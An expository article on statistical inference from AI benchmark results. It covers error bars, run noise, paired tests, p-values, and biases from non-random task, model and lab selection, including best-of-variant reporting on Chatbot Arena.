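# Statistical inference from AI evaluations when tasks, models and labs are not randomly sampled

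## What do error bars and p-values on an AI evaluation claim?

In an AI evaluation, someone runs an AI system on a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or requests that a safe system should refuse, and scores the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many people reuse. The published result is usually the average score, which companies, researchers and governments use to rank systems, track progress and judge whether a system is safe enough to release.

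An AI system's average score over a few hundred tasks depends partly on luck, both in which tasks were included and in how the system responded in that run. Statistical inference uses a limited set of observations to draw conclusions about something wider, with a stated allowance for luck. Evaluation reports use two of its tools: error bars, which mark a range around a score, and significance tests, which produce p-values. A p-value measures how easily luck alone could have produced the difference between two scores. The textbook versions of both tools assume that the observations were drawn at random from a defined population, but evaluation builders rarely choose tasks, models or developers that way. This section explains what error bars and p-values mean when the textbook assumptions do hold.

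### One score and its standard error

A *task* is one scored question, prompt or assignment, and its *score* is often 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The *sample* is the set of tasks in the evaluation, and the *target population* is the set of tasks that a claim is about. If a company advertises a model as good at Python, the target population is something like all the Python work its customers will bring, and a benchmark contains a tiny part of that work.

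In an invented example, models A and B each try the same 500 tasks once. A solves 400 (80%) and B solves 380 (76%). How far might A's 80% have moved if the evaluation had used 500 other tasks?

Much of the recent work on this question builds on a framework from Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines the tasks of a benchmark as random draws from a *superpopulation*, a hypothetical and unlimited pool of tasks that nobody has seen. The quantity of interest is μ, the model's mean score over the whole pool, and the average on the benchmark is an estimate of it. The *standard error* is the standard deviation that this average would have if somebody kept drawing fresh sets of n tasks and running the evaluation again:

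SE = √(Var(s) / n)

Var(s) is the variance of the individual task scores, the average squared distance from their mean. For scores of 0 and 1 it equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of successes. A's standard error is therefore √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, and B's is 1.9. Halving either standard error takes four times as many tasks.

The standard error is easy to confuse with the standard deviation of the task scores, which is 40 points for A. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* describes this as one of the most common data-entry mistakes in meta-analysis.

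A *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, because 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For A, that is 76.5% to 83.5%. Error bars on a chart usually show this interval, though some reports instead print the standard error, which Miller recommends putting in parentheses under each score.

The 95% describes how often the method works. If an evaluator repeatedly drew new tasks and built an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain μ. This long-run rate is called the *coverage*. Any single interval either contains μ or doesn't. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of experiments on how people read statistics, found that many respondents overstate how sure they can be that a particular interval contains the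 true value.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper from MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, uses simulation to check coverage. It treats a fitted success probability for each question as the truth, simulates 1,000 fresh evaluations with four attempts per question, and counts how many intervals contain the true mean. The questions stay the same throughout, so this checks coverage for reruns of one benchmark, whereas Miller's intervals are for drawing a new set of questions.

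### Which tasks came up, and how the run went

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that some variation between runs remains even when the *temperature*, the setting that controls this randomness, is zero. It also notes that most commercial providers either offer no control over the random seed or don't keep results reproducible when their infrastructure changes.

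Miller writes each score as a task mean plus run noise:

s = x + ε

Here x is the model's expected score on that task, the average it would reach over endless attempts, and ε is the accident of one run. If A solves a certain task seven times in ten, then x = 0.7 and any single attempt has an ε of either +0.3 or −0.7. Over many attempts ε averages zero. The variance of the benchmark average splits the same way:

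Var(average) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Var(x) measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this model, and so how much depends on the choice of tasks. E[σ²] is the run noise, averaged over tasks. Now let the evaluator run every task K times and average the results. The accidents partly cancel:

Var(average) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Repeating runs does not change Var(x), because each repeat gives a new ε but the same x. A task that is hard for A is still hard on the tenth attempt. With unlimited repeats, the evaluator would know A's true success rate on each of these 500 tasks but not whether another 500 would have been easier. For the same reason, five runs on each of 500 tasks do not amount to 2,500 independent observations.

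The benefit of repeated runs depends on the model and the tasks. In Miller's worked example, the success probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, which makes run noise twice as large as the variance from task choice. Two runs per task then cut the total variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Repeated runs helped much less on real programming problems. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from the coding-practice site LeetCode, with five runs under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which leaves little run noise to average away. Unlimited runs would narrow the median model's confidence interval by 14% and the most variable model's by 23%. If A behaved like the median model, unlimited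 runs would lower its standard error from 1.8 points to about 1.5. Zhou, Wen and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and they warn that the reductions would be larger on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty.

The standard error measures *variance*, the scatter of results from one repetition to the next, but not *bias*, the error that remains after averaging over all the repetitions. Miller gives an example in which trying to reduce variance introduces bias. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a true/false question ranges evenly from one third to 1 at its normal temperature, for an average of 67%. To reduce noise between runs, an evaluator sets the temperature to zero. The model now always gives its more likely answer, so it always gets a question right if it had a better than even chance before, and otherwise always gets it wrong. The average rises to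 75%, which is 8 points too high as a measurement of the model at its normal temperature. Adding questions would only narrow the error bar around 75%.

The split also shows that one average can estimate two different things. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes them: *benchmark accuracy* is a model's expected score on exactly the tasks in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is its expected score over the wider population of tasks like them. The simple standard error above suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half. Every rerun gives exactly 50%, so there is no uncertainty about benchmark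 accuracy, yet with 500 tasks the formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points because it includes the variation that would come from drawing different tasks.

Zhou and colleagues found that ignoring the distinction and treating all the runs as one sample gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the problems at hand.

### Comparing two models

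A's lead over B is 4 points. The full counts look like this:

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| A fails | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 380 | 120 | 500 |

If A and B had faced separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.8² + 1.9²) = 2.6 points. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives the *z-score*, here 1.5, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

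But A and B faced the same tasks, so an evaluator can subtract B's score from A's on each one. The difference is +1 on 60 tasks, −1 on 40 and 0 on the other 400. Its variance is 0.2 − 0.04² = 0.198, so the *paired* standard error is √(0.198 / 500), or 2.0 points. Now z is about 2.0, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from roughly 0.1 to 7.9 points.

The gain comes from the correlation between the models. Tasks that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, so an unlucky draw with many hard tasks pulls both scores down and hardly touches the gap. Miller gives the relation as

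SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks. In the example r is 0.42. Two models with the same totals but unrelated successes would disagree on about 172 tasks, and A and B disagree on only 100. With r = 0 the formula falls back to the unpaired one.

The interval for the difference between A and B just excludes zero, but a reader with only a bar chart would miss this because A's own interval (76.5% to 83.5%) overlaps B's (72.3% to 79.7%).

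Pairing removes the noise from task choice but leaves the run noise of both models. Repeated runs therefore help more in a comparison than they do for a single score, as Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across a very large number of model pairs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to separate them at the usual threshold. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and pairing with many averaged runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. The modest gains that Zhou and colleagues measured are consistent with this, because they were for one model at a time and at a lower temperature. Wang also suggests that, with one run per task, the paired standard error is roughly the standard error of either model alone. The example fits this rule of thumb, with 2.0 points against 1.8. All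 of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so it is an open question whether the rule holds for other kinds of evaluation.

Published comparisons are increasingly paired. *TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with Earth-system data, puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead of Qwen3.5-35B by 0.193 on its tool-use score, with a 95% interval from 0.172 to 0.214. Its developers computed the interval with a *bootstrap*. They randomly drew a set of tasks of the original size from the benchmark, allowing repeats, recomputed the paired difference, and did this 2,000 times. The spread of the 2,000 results estimates how much the difference would vary across fresh draws of tasks. The gap is about 18 standard errors, so a significance test adds little. Cases like A's lead over B are more common and harder to settle.

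### The p-value and what goes into it

A *p-value* is the probability, under a stated set of assumptions, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The assumption under test is the *null hypothesis*, here that A and B have the same mean score over the superpopulation. If that were true, about 4.5% of fresh draws of 500 tasks would still produce a gap of 4 points or more in either direction, so p ≈ 0.045. This is not the probability that the models are equally good, which also depends on how plausible equality was before the test.

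A result with p below 0.05 counts as statistically significant only by convention. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, which sets out the American Statistical Association's position, opens with the statistician George Cobb's complaint that colleges teach 0.05 because journals use it, and journals use it because colleges teach it. Because A's result is so close to this threshold, a new draw of 500 tasks would reach p < 0.05 only about half the time, even if A's true lead were exactly 4 points. By Miller's sample-size formula, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting that lead needs about 970 tasks.

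The stated assumptions include more than "A and B are equal". In *The Value of p-Values*, the statistician Philip Stark (2016) objects to separating the null hypothesis from the "underlying assumptions". He counts everything that goes into the calculation as part of the null hypothesis. For the 0.045 above, that includes three conditions besides the equality of A and B.

- The 500 tasks are random draws from the population that the claim is about. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark scores license people to infer, adds that the tasks must be independent of the models, which rules out tasks that a developer used in training.
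- The draws are independent of one another, so that the inclusion of one task does not make a similar one more likely. Tasks that come in groups call for a different formula, the clustered standard error.
- The sample is large enough for the normal approximation, which supplies the 1.96 and turns z into p. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that on small benchmarks the approximation gives error bars that are too narrow.

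Even with 500 tasks the approximation matters a little. Only the 100 tasks on which A and B disagree bear on which is better, and under the null hypothesis each of those is equally likely to favor A or B. The exact probability of a split at least as lopsided as 60 to 40 is 0.057, which moves the result to just above the customary 0.05 threshold. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis and the sampling assumptions taken together. A may really be better than B, or the tasks may not be the independent random draws that the formula requires.

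## How are tasks, models and labs chosen?

Few real benchmarks start with a random draw like the one in the example of A and B. Models and labs are included in a comparison because somebody had access to them, could afford to run them or chose to publish their scores. These choices can introduce bias that collecting more data in the same way does not remove.

### Tasks come from what is at hand

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how benchmark builders choose their tasks. They started with 46,114 articles in the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and narrowed these to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then coded the 445 articles.

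| Method | How the builder picks tasks | Used at all | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Defines a space of tasks and picks from it by judgment | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Keeps the items in a larger set that satisfy stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | Takes data that are easy to get | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random | Defines a space of tasks and draws from it at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

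Many benchmarks mix methods, so the shares overlap. Convenience sampling has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. In its results, 27.0% of benchmarks combined convenience sampling with other methods and another 12.3% used it alone, but in its recommendations 27.0% is the total. The percentages are also approximate. The team reviewed 46 of the articles twice, and agreement between the two reviews, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The count also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

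Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so at most 16% could have combined these methods with the random task sampling that justifies them.

A random sample also supports claims only about the source it was drawn from. One benchmark in the review tested how well models rewrite informal text as academic prose, using random samples of such text from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers. A standard error computed from these samples applies to other informal passages from Semantic Scholar, but not to a student's first draft.

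Reuse is common among the benchmarks, with 42.6% taking data from existing benchmarks and 7.7% taking all their tasks from another one. A benchmark built this way inherits any selection bias in its source. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so scores on them would not predict performance on larger numbers, where Bean and colleagues say language models struggle. An evaluator who wanted to measure arithmetic in general could add every past AIME paper and end up with a narrow interval around the wrong value. The 47.5% of builders who generated extra examples with a language model run the same risk if those examples imitate an unrepresentative set.

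Reused tasks have also been public for longer, so it is more likely that a developer trained a model on them. A model that has seen the answers scores too high, so the direction of this error is known. Tasks can also resemble one another because they share a source. For example, SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, takes many tasks from each of a few code repositories.

### Filtering tasks against current models

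Some benchmark builders run existing models on candidate tasks and use the results to decide which tasks to keep. The benchmark's difficulty then depends on which models they ran.

Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate questions. Models F and G each solve 700 of them, including 560 that both solve. To get a harder test, the builder discards everything F solved. On the 300 questions that remain, F scores 0 and G solves 140, or 47%, although the two models were level on the full set. (A rerun might lift F a little above zero, because some of its failures may have been bad luck.)

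The builders of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into repeating common misconceptions, filtered their questions in this way. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes how they ran a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on a large number of questions and discarded those it answered correctly. They then wrote a second group of questions, inspired by the remaining ones, without filtering them. GPT-3 models do significantly better on the second group. An error bar on the filtered group would refer to a superpopulation of questions that one particular model got wrong, and nobody can draw a new sample by the same procedure because that model is no longer available.

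Filtering can reorder other models too. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), researchers filtered several language datasets with the AFLite algorithm, using filter models of different strengths. Stronger filters lowered the scores of every model tested. With the strongest filters, all the models' scores on two of the datasets fell to between 35% and 45%, close enough that a few questions could change the ranking. The researchers also warn that the test may be unfairly hard for a model built on the same pretrained base as the filter.

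A different filtering rule can favor the models used to filter. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety for Japanese-language models, keeps a harmful question only if at least two of five model families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen) refused it. Refusal counts as safe behavior, so those families start with an advantage. To check for this bias, the developers compared 15 models from the filtering families with three outside models on 2,345 questions. Two of the filtering families had elevated safety scores, but the developers note that both are known for strong safety training. With only three outside models, it is hard to distinguish a filtering advantage from a real difference in safety, and adding more questions would not change that.

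### Which models have scores

An evaluation of several models produces a table with one row per model, one column per task and a score in each cell. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, calls this table the *response matrix* and describes why real ones have gaps. LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of problems from programming competitions, has a matrix of 72 models by 1,055 problems, with 88.8% of the cells filled. Newer models have attempted all 1,055 problems, but older models have scores only on the 713 or 880 in earlier versions. Newer models also tend to be more capable, so the gaps are informative about a model's ability.

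Simple averages can mislead when models attempt different sets of problems. Suppose an older model attempted only the first 713 problems and solved 60% of them, but would have solved 40% of the 342 that came later. A new model with the same abilities attempts all 1,055 and averages 53.5%, so it looks 6.5 points worse. If the later problems were easier than the first 713, the new model would look better instead. An evaluator could compare the two models on the 713 problems they share, but those problems may have been public when the new model's developer collected its training data.

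Some scores are also missing because of cost or access. Evaluators run expensive models on fewer benchmarks, and they can't run a closed model on a benchmark that requires a local copy of the model. Some models have no score on benchmarks where people expected them to do badly, which makes their average over the remaining benchmarks too high. Most methods for filling in missing scores assume that the gaps are random, which isn't true in any of these cases.

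The gaps can be much larger than in LiveCodeBench. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, an archive of responses to individual tasks from 444 models. Each dataset covers between 11 and 252 of those models. The archive holds about 10.7 million responses to 160,000 tasks, roughly 15% of what it would hold if every model had responded to every task.

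Refusals raise a similar problem within a single evaluation. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions. Desai and colleagues scored each refusal as wrong, so the model could score at most 33% even if all its answers were correct. Dropping the refusals would give an average over the 334 questions it answered, which may not be typical of the test.

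For AI agents, evaluators also need a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. The Stanford chapter reports that Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, has results for 128 of the 1,302 possible pairings of 42 models and 31 scaffolds. If a model appears only with a good scaffold, its score includes the scaffold's contribution.

### What labs submit and publish

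Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected a sample of these matchups between January and March 2025 and found that companies were testing unreleased model variants under anonymous names. Meta had 27 such variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The companies did not have to publish these variants' ratings.

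Publishing only the best rating introduces a bias even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose a lab submits N identical copies of a model with true rating β. Each measured rating β̂ differs from β by luck, and the lab publishes the highest:

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > β

If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the published rating is on average about 0.56σ too high for two copies, 1.5σ for ten and 2σ for 27.

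Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without disclosing that the entries were identical. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with confidence intervals of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error σ of each rating is about 11 points, and the highest rating among 27 identical copies would be about 22 points too high on average.

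LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a lab that can publish the higher of two noisy ratings benefits from the noise.

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated families of variants and report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the simulation's spread of ratings (σ) was arbitrary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. The choice of σ explains much of the disagreement. A gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies a σ of about 5, and a gain of 50 points from 20 implies about 27. A σ of 27 is well above the voting noise in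 the Aya-Vision experiment, so it would have to come mostly from real differences between variants. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help a lab find its best variant.

Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard that LMArena runs, so both sides have a stake in the argument. They also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs and infer that only some providers knew about the option. LMArena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that private testing is open to everyone.

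New votes on the released model can remove the part of the gain that came from luck, if the released model is the one the lab tested. They don't remove the effect of choosing a variant because Arena users like it. That variant may really be the best one for Arena users but no better than the others for a hospital or a software company, and more votes from the same users would only measure their preference more precisely.

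Since September 2025, LMArena has accounted for luck in private test scores by marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Labs may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time.

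Labs have even more freedom in their own reports, where they choose both the evaluations and the conditions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no broad safety protocol that was used consistently across leading models. Organizations differ in how they score answers and how many attempts they give an attacker, among other things, so even published results are hard to compare.

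The choice of benchmark can also affect which models look good. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a multiple-choice test about social stereotypes, is often the only bias benchmark reported in recent commercial releases. It was the only one for GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. Across the 53 models, rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. A model that reasons well may therefore look less biased on BBQ than on other bias tests, though this does not show that labs chose BBQ for that reason.

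The number of unpublished results is usually unknown. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard evaluation reports, includes questions about unreported tests of earlier model versions and about results from a version other than the one released. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a score is the only one a lab obtained or the best of 27.

| Level | Usual selection route | Likely direction of bias |
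|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Convenience, including reuse of exams and older benchmarks | Unknown in general; upward if developers trained on the tasks |
| Tasks | Discarding tasks that a filter model solves | Downward, most of all for the filter model and possibly its relatives |
| Tasks | Keeping harmful prompts that filter models refuse | Upward for the safety scores of the filter models |
| Models | Release date, with older models missing newer tasks | Upward for older models if the newer tasks are harder, downward if they are easier |
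| Models | Cost and access | Unknown |
| Models | Skipping benchmarks where a poor score is likely | Upward |
| Labs | Publishing the best of several private variants | Upward; fresh votes remove the part due to luck |
| Labs | Choosing which evaluations to report | Upward if labs leave out poor results; size unknown |

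## What does a significance test mean for hand-picked tasks?

Of the 500 tasks, A alone solved 60 and B alone solved 40, which gives A a 4-point lead. If the tasks are independent random draws from a wider pool, the lead has a p-value of about 0.045. If the evaluator picked the tasks by hand, the same calculation still gives 0.045, but the meaning of that p-value depends on what the reader takes to be random. Four common answers to that question lead to different p-values for the same data.

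| Reading | What could have come out differently | p for A's lead | What a small p supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | How each run went | 0.005, with the run noise assumed below | A has the higher expected score on these 500 tasks |
| Superpopulation | Which tasks came up and how each run went | 0.045 | A has the higher expected score over a wider pool, if the tasks behave like random draws from it |
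| Permutation | Which model got which of the two results on each task | 0.057 | The models differ on at least one of these tasks |
| Refusal | Nothing with a known probability | None | Nothing |

### The 500 tasks as the whole population

An evaluator can decide to make no claim beyond the tasks tested. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, give the example of a researcher who wants to know what share of the residents in a shelter for abused women want restraining orders. If the aim is to plan for the current residents, they are the whole population and there is no sampling error to estimate. The result then supports no conclusion about future residents or other shelters. Similarly, a developer who reruns the same 500 tasks before each release to check that an update hasn't broken anything can treat those tasks as the whole population.

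Survey statistics has a formula that covers both samples and full counts. Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, give the standard error of a mean as

SE = √((1 − n/N) × s² / n)

where n units are a random sample from a population of N, and s² is the variance of the scores. If the 500 tasks were a random half of a pool of 1,000, A's standard error would fall from 1.8 points to 1.3. If they were the entire pool, it would be zero.

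That zero covers only the choice of tasks. A language model's score can still change when somebody reruns it, so the evaluator has run noise left to estimate. With K runs per task, the standard error for the fixed benchmark is

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ σᵢ² / K)

where σᵢ² is the variance between runs on task i. Estimating σᵢ² takes at least two runs per task.

Suppose reruns of the invented example show that each model gives the same result every time on 400 of the tasks. On the other 100, each model succeeds half the time. Among the 400 stable tasks, A always solves 35 that B always fails, and B always solves 15 that A always fails. A's true lead on this benchmark is therefore 20 tasks, or 4 percentage points. Each unstable task adds a variance of 0.25 per model, so the standard error of the lead from a single run is √(100 × 0.5) / 500, or 1.4 points. Dividing 4 by 1.4 gives a z-score of 2.8 and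 a p-value of 0.005. With ten runs per task, the standard error drops to 0.45 points. Given enough runs, an evaluator can make any real difference on a fixed benchmark statistically significant, however small.

### The 500 tasks as a sample

Most people who read a benchmark result want to know how the models would do on other tasks. The p-value of 0.045 is relevant to that question only if the 500 tasks behave like random draws from a superpopulation.

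Berk and Freedman distinguish two versions of this assumption. In one, the population is real and only the random draw is imaginary. For example, an evaluator might treat 500 hand-picked programming problems as a random sample of all the problems that users reported on a certain website last year. Someone could test this by drawing a real random sample of those problems and comparing the two. In the other version, the population is imaginary as well, such as "all tasks of this kind". Berk and Freedman write that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary", and they call this definition circular because the population is whatever the tasks could have been a random sample of.

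Hirschauer and colleagues are slightly more permissive. Discussing a study of education and birth rates that covers every UN member state, they say it might be reasonable to imagine a superpopulation if the process that produced the data is stable and will continue for a stated period. By that standard, an evaluator could defend a superpopulation more easily for a steady stream of customer requests than for puzzles that a team wrote once for a benchmark.

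The choice of tasks matters most when A's lead depends on the kind of task. Suppose 300 of the 500 tasks are algorithm puzzles, on which A solves 24 more than B (a lead of 8 points), and 200 involve maintaining existing code, on which B solves four more (a lead of 2 points). For a company whose work is 90% maintenance, A's expected lead is 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 2 = −1 point, so B is the slightly better choice. Adding thousands of tasks in the same three-to-two mix would make A's overall lead highly significant, but B would still be better for this company.

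Hand-picking does no harm to a comparison if it is unrelated to the difference between the models:

E[s_A − s_B | the builder chose the task] = E[s_A − s_B]

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores on a task, and the right-hand side is an average over the whole target population. This condition is weaker than random sampling. A builder who prefers hard tasks will lower both scores but may leave the gap between them close to its population value. No calculation on the 500 tasks can confirm the condition, because it depends on tasks outside the benchmark.

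The spread in scores between tasks can be many times larger than the error bar on a fixed benchmark. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, tested four language models on XQuAD, a question-answering benchmark in several languages. They drew five answers per question and scored them by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Within one language, a model's score had an average standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.8 points between runs, depending on the model. Resampling the questions with a bootstrap gave a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.2 points, which already includes run noise because each resample used the answers from one run. Between languages, the standard deviation was 5 to 12 points. A prediction of a model's score in an untested language has to allow for this spread between languages, even if the scores in the tested languages are measured almost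 perfectly.

### NIST's two targets and the mixed model

The fixed-benchmark and superpopulation readings correspond to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) compares ways of estimating both, using simulated data and the results of 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages).

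| Method | For benchmark accuracy | For generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval: standard deviation of question scores divided by √n | Too wide | Valid |
| Averages over repeated runs, with a separate formula for each target | Valid and much narrower | Valid and somewhat narrower |
| Generalized linear mixed model | Not part of NIST's published comparison | Narrowest, with further assumptions |

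The usual interval accounts for the variation from drawing new questions, which matters only for generalized accuracy. The interval is valid for generalized accuracy if the questions are random draws from the superpopulation. In the rerun example, A's usual standard error is 1.8 points, while the standard error from run noise alone is 1.0. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST points out.

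A *generalized linear mixed model* describes the chance of success on each question instead of averaging the scores directly. In a simple version, the probability p that model m solves task i satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = θₘ + bᵢ, with bᵢ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, θₘ is the model's ability, and bᵢ measures how easy the task is. The bᵢ are *random effects*, deviations that the analyst treats as draws from a common distribution, here a bell curve with standard deviation τ. Generalized accuracy is the success probability averaged over that curve. If A solves a task of average difficulty 80% of the time and τ is 2, its generalized accuracy is about 70%, because its success rate falls more on harder tasks than it rises on easier ones.

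Keller and colleagues found that a well-specified mixed model gives much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as the simpler methods, with narrower intervals. The mixed model can also distinguish tasks with similar average scores. For example, a set of AI models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". The AI models were more consistent between runs on the penguin task, but their success varied more between questions. An evaluator who wants a tighter estimate would therefore gain relatively more from adding questions to the penguin task and adding runs to the fallacies task.

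The estimated difficulties can also expose problems in a benchmark. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that task difficulties follow a bell curve and that the same tasks are hard for every model. Analysts can partly check these assumptions, for example by plotting the estimated difficulties, but they can't see the difficulties of tasks the builders left out. If the builders picked unusually hard tasks, the bell curve describes tasks like those, and the model's generalized accuracy is its accuracy on a population of such tasks.

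### Swapping the two models' results

A permutation test does not require a population of tasks. The evaluator tosses a coin for each task, swaps A's and B's results if it lands heads, and then recomputes A's lead across all tasks. The p-value is the share of all possible combinations of swaps that give either model a lead at least as large as the real one. Swaps change nothing on the 400 tasks where the models agree, so the p-value depends only on the 100 disagreements and equals the exact value of 0.057 given earlier.

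Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes a free software package that runs this test. For up to 12 tasks it works through every possible pattern of swaps, and for larger sets it draws patterns at random. The package also offers McNemar's test, a shortcut for pass-or-fail scores that uses only the tasks on which the models disagree. With its usual small correction for whole numbers, it gives

χ² = (|60 − 40| − 1)² / (60 + 40) = 3.61

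which again corresponds to p ≈ 0.057.

The null hypothesis is that A and B have the same distribution of scores on each of the 500 tasks. For pass-or-fail tasks that each model runs once, this means both models have the same chance of passing any given task, though that chance may vary between tasks. Runs on different tasks must also be independent. Under these conditions, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either model, no matter who picked the tasks or why. The argument fails only if somebody picked the tasks by looking at the results being tested.

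Rejecting such a strict hypothesis establishes little, because the hypothesis is false if the models differ on even one task. Suppose an evaluator runs each model ten times on one task, and A passes every time while B always fails. There are 184,756 ways to divide the 20 results into two groups of ten, and only two are this lopsided, so p is about 0.00001. The evaluator has strong evidence that A and B differ on that task, but no evidence about the other 499 tasks or any task outside the benchmark. Berk and Freedman make a similar point about combining several randomized experiments. Rejecting the hypothesis that a treatment had no effect in any of them shows that it affected some people in some of the experiments, but its effect on others may be quite different.

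The permutation test gives a much larger p-value than the fixed-benchmark calculation, although both keep the same 500 tasks. In the rerun example, about 50 of the 100 disagreements recur on every run. The permutation test still treats them as coin tosses, because under its null hypothesis they could have gone either way. The lead therefore has a standard error of 2.0 points across swaps but only 1.4 across reruns. The reruns are more useful to an evaluator who cares about the average on these tasks. If both models were fully deterministic, a single disagreement would disprove the permutation test's null hypothesis, and the test's p-value would serve no purpose.

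### Refusing to give a p-value

Berk and Freedman's main argument is that random sampling is a factual claim about how the data came about, and that the claim is false for most convenience samples. In one of their examples, 34% of the people on probation in a jurisdiction are black, but 45% of the 119 cited for technical violations are. The usual test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.01, but only if the analyst assumes that race-neutral supervision would work like 119 random draws.

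Probation officers may not decide each case independently. Berk and Freedman suppose that an officer has a 50% chance of citing a person if the previous person was cited, and a 10% chance if not. For 100 cases with 17 citations, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.038, but the correct value is 0.058. In a second version, the officer is influenced by one of the previous four cases, chosen at random. The correct standard error rises to 0.062, yet the correlation between neighboring cases is only about 0.12, so an analyst would be unlikely to notice the dependence.

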